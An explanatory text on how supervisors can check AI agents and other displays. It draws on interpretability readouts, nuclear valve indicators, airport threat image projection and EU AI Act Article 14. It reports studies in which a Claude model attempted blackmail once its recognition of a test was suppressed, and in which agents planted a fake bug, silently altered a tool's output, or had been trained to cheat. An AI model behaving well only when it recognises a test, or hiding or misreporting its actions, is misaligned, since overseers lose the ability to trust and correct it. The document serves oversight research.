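Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Supervisors may mistake this text for a direct view of how the model decides. The model writes it just as it writes a self-report, so its faithfulness also needs evidence. The reasoning can leave out something that affected the decision or give a reason that played no part in it. Supervisors may also see just a shortened version. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained reasoning text, and its median length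 was 40 characters, which suggests that the text was a summary.

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of the first problem in an invented scenario. A Claude model working as an office assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The readout included words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the story. In 71% of 180 runs on six versions of the scenario, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. It did not do so in the other 29%, although it had read the same six texts.

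The researchers then removed the parts of the internal activity that corresponded to such words. The model called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Recognising the test had apparently helped prevent blackmail. In a run where the reasoning did not mention a test, a supervisor might have attributed the model's good behaviour entirely to its principles. Its principles did seem to matter, since it still refused in 93% of runs after the change. But all six versions of the scenario share much the same story, so the percentages may not apply to other situations.

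OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent set by its design. They feared that other companies might extend the design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Supervisors would then have to depend more on action logs and internal readouts.

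### Words without sentences

A readout from the Jacobian lens is a list of words that doesn't show how they relate to one another. In one safety test, a Claude model received invented search results, and its readout included "fake" and "fraud", apparently because it had recognised a trick. In another, a model that had failed to find a bug planted one and prepared to present it as a discovery, and "fake" appeared again. The word accompanied caution in the first test and dishonesty in the second, so a supervisor would have to read the surrounding text to tell which was present, just as an operator who sees a frightened face has to find out what it refers to.

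A word can also appear in the readout without affecting what the model does. In an experiment with Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared at similar rates whether the model was naming the language, answering a question that depended on it or continuing the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the internal activity changed the answers to the questions, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

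A model can also use information that the readout doesn't show. When a model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could go unnoticed in the same way if training had made it automatic. The method also works poorly for concepts that have no single-token name, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts.

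One test of whether the lens could detect dishonest tendencies used a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens's readout of this model often included words such as "secretly" and "trick" near the start of the reply. These words almost never appeared in its readout of a comparison model without that training. This is promising, but 40 requests are too few to estimate how often the readout would raise a false alarm in everyday use. Even if these words had never appeared for the comparison model, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

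Even a low false-alarm rate could be a problem when deception is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sessions involve deception, and that an alarm based on the readout catches 9 of them but also goes off in 2% of honest sessions. The supervisor gets 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. The alarm would still narrow the search from 10,000 sessions to about 209, which could be worthwhile if each takes only a few minutes to check. But a supervisor who took every alarm as proof of deception would usually be wrong.

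Independent checking has only begun. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache comment on the work, which the researchers revised partly in response to their questions. Such criticism is useful but does not replace replication by another group. Outsiders can compute readouts for open models, whose internal numbers are public, but not for closed commercial models unless the developer gives them access. Users of a closed model would therefore have to trust the developer's display as well as the model's own reports.

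The experiments also tested the lens on models and did not measure whether supervisors judge an agent's work better when they can see the readout. Measuring this would take a study like the one with the talking periscope assistant, comparing supervisors' d′ with and without the readout.

In several of the safety tests, a supervisor could have found the problem from the log. One agent replaced a tool's incorrect output with the correct value and did not disclose the change, while "hiding" and "secret" appeared in the readout of the model's internal activity. Anyone who compared the tool's output in the log with the agent's answer would have seen the substitution. The edit that planted the false bug would also appear in a log. A readout could help a supervisor choose which logs to open. It would add most when every logged action looks ordinary, for example when an agent recognises that it is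 being tested and behaves well for that reason.

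## Rules and tests for checking a display

Regulators require some checks on displays, and organisations can run others themselves. The right check depends on where the error might arise. For example, testing operators can show whether they misread the screen, but not whether a stuck float is giving it a false reading.

### Measuring the valve itself

The lamp at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the relief valve, not the valve's position. After the accident, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plant owners to install in the control room either a reliable, direct indication of the position of relief and safety valves or a reliable device that indicates flow. The NRC's *References and Guidance* still lists direct indication of these valves' position among the federal regulations that apply to plant instruments.

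A switch on a valve's stem measures the stem's position, not the flow through the valve. EPRI, a research institute that works for the electricity industry, evaluated acoustic sensors, which detect flow from outside the valve or the pipe beside it. Steam rushing through an open valve is far louder than the background noise when the valve is tightly shut. If the stem breaks and the valve stays open, the switch may indicate "closed" while the acoustic sensor still picks up the steam. If the valve is open but has no steam behind it, only the switch will show that it is open.

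A leaking valve also makes noise, so someone has to choose the noise level that indicates an open valve. The operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to a pipe that a leak kept hot, and a crew could grow used to a noisy pipe in the same way.

In 1985, NRC staff asked the Nuclear Safety Information Center to search plants' event reports for problems with valve-position indicators. They concluded that wrong indications were too infrequent to justify relying only on indicators at the valve. But a valve wrongly shown as closed gets into an event report only if somebody discovers that it is open, so the search may have missed some errors.

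In *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004), the BWR Owners' Group, which represents owners of boiling-water reactors, told the regulator that separate valve indicators for use after an accident had not provided the expected safety benefits. The owners had an interest in dropping the requirement for them, but they could still be right. An indicator improves safety only if it can change what the crew does, and knowing the valve's position helps little if the crew would respond to falling pressure the same way regardless.

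Some plants have two indicators for each valve, which lets the crew check one against the other. If one fails, the crew can still read the valve's position but can no longer check that reading. At least one owner has nevertheless argued that losing one indicator is not a safety concern because the other still works.

### What the control-room guidelines recommend

NUREG-0700, last revised in July 2020, contains the guidelines NRC staff use to review control-room designs. It recommends showing the actual status of equipment when a task requires it, and making clear whether a display shows actual or only commanded status. The lamp at Three Mile Island would have failed this test because it showed only what a valve had been commanded to do.

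The NRC also recommends that each change in a display correspond to one plant state, so that operators cannot read the same picture in two ways. A designer can meet this guideline only where different plant states produce different sensor readings. In the earlier example of a leaking tank, even a carefully designed ecological display looked the same for a leak as for an outflow meter that read too low.

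A display is easier to check if operators can see the readings behind it. NUREG-0700 distinguishes *integral* displays, which combine readings into one sign and omit the readings themselves, from *configural* displays, which combine them into a shape but keep each one visible. A face that looks frightened when a tank runs low is an integral display. A polygon whose corners are separate readings is configural, so an operator who doubts the overall shape can check the reading at each corner.

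NRC recommends giving operators access to the rules or calculations behind any such display. An operator who wondered why the face looked frightened could then find out that its expression changes whenever the level drops below 35%. Designers who sell the same display to several plants should also check that its rules are correct for each plant, and owners who modify a plant should update the display to match.

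### Stale and invalid data

A display can keep showing a reading after it is out of date. If the connection to a tank fails while the level is 60%, the screen may keep showing 60% as the tank empties. The NRC recommends adding the time to a display when operators need to know how current the information is. If operators can freeze a display to read it, the screen should show an obvious reminder that it is frozen, preferably a flashing message.

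The time shown with a reading has to be the time of the measurement, because a clock in the corner of the screen keeps running after the connection to the sensor has failed. Even with a correct time label, an operator can't detect a stuck float from the label, because the float's transmitter still sends a new "60%" every second.

Operators sometimes notice a dead sensor because its reading has become too steady. The NRC recommends setting a display's sensitivity to minimise normal random variation, which makes the screen easier to read but removes that clue. A designer who smooths a reading could add a separate check for whether it has stayed exactly the same for an hour.

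To mark data as invalid, a system needs a way to recognise that they are wrong, such as comparing them with another reading. NUREG-0700 has a separate section on faulty instruments and displays. NRC based the guidance on standards, experiments, plants' operating experience and past failures of digital instruments. Deteriorating sensors can hide a real problem or make a healthy plant look faulty. NRC therefore recommends training operators in how a display can fail and how each failure changes what the display shows.

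The mark also has to be hard to miss. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver added small letters to its screen but kept showing coordinates, which the officers read about thirty times. A safer receiver would have removed the coordinates, so that anyone who wanted them had to notice that something was wrong. An officer who needed a rough estimate in an emergency could press a button to get it, and would then know it was an estimate.

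A lamp that goes out when a valve closes also goes out when its bulb fails, so a dark lamp can be ambiguous. A silent alarm can be just as ambiguous, and the NRC recommends that the system that produces auditory signals be testable.

### Sources that do not fail together

A second sensor is useful as a check if it is unlikely to fail at the same time and in the same way as the first. Suppose two sensors are each wrong, without anyone noticing, 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are wrong

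0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time

If every failure has a cause that affects both sensors, both are wrong 1% of the time, and the second sensor adds nothing. Most pairs are somewhere in between. Let *p* be how often each sensor is wrong, and *s* the share of its failures that come from a cause it has in common with the other. Then, approximately,

chance that both are wrong = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

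The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both sensors wrong | In 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 |
| All | 1% | 100 |

Even if only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the chance that both sensors are wrong doubles. Once the share reaches one in ten, making each sensor's own parts more reliable barely helps, and the designer would do better to look for what the sensors have in common. The sensors might use the same power supply or software, or a technician might have calibrated both against the same faulty reference.

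Two wrong sensors can still be useful if they are wrong in different ways, because their disagreement shows the operator that there is a problem. If each sensor is independently wrong 1% of the time, exactly one of the two is wrong about 2% of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). The operator can't tell from the disagreement which sensor is wrong, but a third independent sensor would usually show this. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm could not detect the fault because it compared two estimates that had drifted together.

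People who check AI agents can easily mistake a second language model's approval for independent evidence. If that model reads only the agent's summary, it depends on the same text as the supervisor. The action log gives it better evidence, but if it is a copy of the agent's model, it may share the agent's blind spots. Zhu and Cai observe that groups of agents can add correlated failures as well as specialised skills, and they argue that verification has to compare the observed state of the world with what the user wanted.

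The way an agent acts affects how easily the result can be checked. When it sends a structured request to a service, the service can check and record the request and return data about the result. If the agent instead clicks through a website, the result may be harder to establish. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent, with tests and a record of changed lines, may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates an account by reading the screen.

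Suppose an agent reports that it has paid a supplier $400. Software outside the agent can check this by getting the account balance from the bank before and after the payment. If the agent fetches the balance and writes it in its report, the supervisor is still relying on the agent. Even a balance taken directly from the bank shows only that $400 left the account, so the supervisor also needs the name on the payment to know that it went to the right supplier.

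### Planting a case with a known answer

Real weapons in luggage are too rare to show how well an airport screener detects them. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is suspicious, and the software then reveals that the weapon was fake. The airport can calculate a detection rate because it knows which images had a weapon added.

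The pictures of fictitious weapons may also improve detection. Experiments on visual search have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Inserting the pictures makes targets more common, which may help screeners stay alert. The detection rate measured with these pictures may therefore not hold at an airport that stops inserting them.

The rate applies only to the kinds of weapon in the software's library, as the software draws them. A screener who learns to recognise a slightly unnatural outline could score well and still miss a real weapon. The software adds the picture after the machine has scanned the bag, so the test checks only the screener. A screener could get a perfect score on a machine that shows real knives as faint smudges. Testing the scanner as well requires putting a real object through it.

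An organisation that uses AI agents could run both kinds of test. To test the supervisor, it could plant errors in finished work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. To test the agent's report, it could give the agent a job that cannot succeed, such as uploading a file to a server that accepts files and then discards them. An agent that reports faithfully would state that the upload failed or that it could not confirm the upload. If the agent reports success, the organisation learns that the display can show failed work as successful, which no test of the supervisor would reveal.

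The planted errors should include omissions from a report as well as false statements. The organisation would also have to remove each error before anyone used the work, and record how often supervisors reject good work.

Measuring a supervisor's detection rate with planted errors takes time. Suppose he reviews 50 jobs a day and one contains a planted error. After 20 working days, he has caught 16 of 20, or 80%. The 95% interval for his true detection rate is about 58–92%, which is too wide to show whether he misses one error in ten or four in ten. If he caught 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 74–85%, but that would take most of a year. An organisation could get results sooner by pooling data from many supervisors, but the average could hide someone who misses most errors.

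The experiment with silent coding defects resembled a short trial of this method, but it could not show whether occasional planted errors would keep someone attentive through months of mostly correct work. They might not, because a visible failure seemed to sharpen participants' attention only briefly.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as the Claude model did in the blackmail scenario. If an agent recognises the server that discards files, it might report honestly there and less honestly elsewhere. Test jobs should therefore look like ordinary ones, which is easier if the organisation builds them from real failures in its own records.

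### Links from a claim to its evidence

Planted errors measure how a supervisor or an agent performs in general, but a supervisor also has to decide whether to believe a particular report. Linking each claim in the report to the logged action behind it could help. The NRC recommends similar links for control rooms, between high-level displays and the more detailed information beneath them.

In the invented payment example from the previous section, the agent reported, "I edited the payment code and ran the tests." A link from "ran the tests" would open the fifth action in the log, and a link from "edited the payment code" would open the ninth. The developer could then see that the tests had run before the edit.

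But links from claims cannot show what the report left out. The same agent had also deleted a folder of saved data, and the report had no sentence about it to click on. To show such actions, the display would need links from the log to the report, so that it could list the actions that no claim covers. That list would contain eight of the ten actions, most of them harmless. If the software showed only actions that changed something, the list would shrink to the deletion and an edit to the settings, both of which the developer would want to know about.

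In the 2026 study of Magentic-UI by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, links from a checklist to matching text and screenshots did not help people catch more wrong answers. Links make evidence quicker to find, but readers still have to open it and judge whether it is sufficient. The agent had written some of the linked text itself, and linking one of an agent's statements to another provides no independent check.

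A link that nobody opens can also give a claim more credibility than it deserves. One safeguard would be to mark each link to show whether it opens the agent's own text, a logged command, or a result from an outside service. A claim with no evidence should look different from the others before anyone clicks on it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, and some AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that edits a company's website would usually not count as high-risk.

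The high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since many participants in Bijsterbosch's air traffic experiment accepted wrong advice despite being suspicious.

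Gaube and colleagues, whose framework partly responds to Article 14, observe that people who call for human oversight typically do not specify what it should involve. They propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they distinguish three levels of ambition. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, the person must also recognise bad output and decide whether to override it. In *synergy*, the most demanding level, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

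These levels need different displays. Suppose software looks for bleeding in brain scans. Handover may only require alerting a radiologist when the software cannot process a scan. To detect errors, the radiologist needs the scan itself and enough time to read it, because the software may confidently report "no bleeding" when there is some. A hospital could provide only the alert and call it human oversight, even though nobody could catch a confident mistake. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor arrangements can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

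Article 14 mentions human-machine interface tools but sets no detailed standard for them. It does not specify whether a display must separate measured facts from what the system reports about itself, how it should mark stale data, or whether the overseer needs a second source. It sets no minimum detection rate and does not require tests with planted errors. Another article requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically but does not require a display to link what it shows to those records. Technical standards may supply some of these details.

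Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by recognising faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The protection this gives depends on what the two people see. If each would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 1%. If both look at the same blurred photograph beside the same high match score, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and both could confirm close to 10%.
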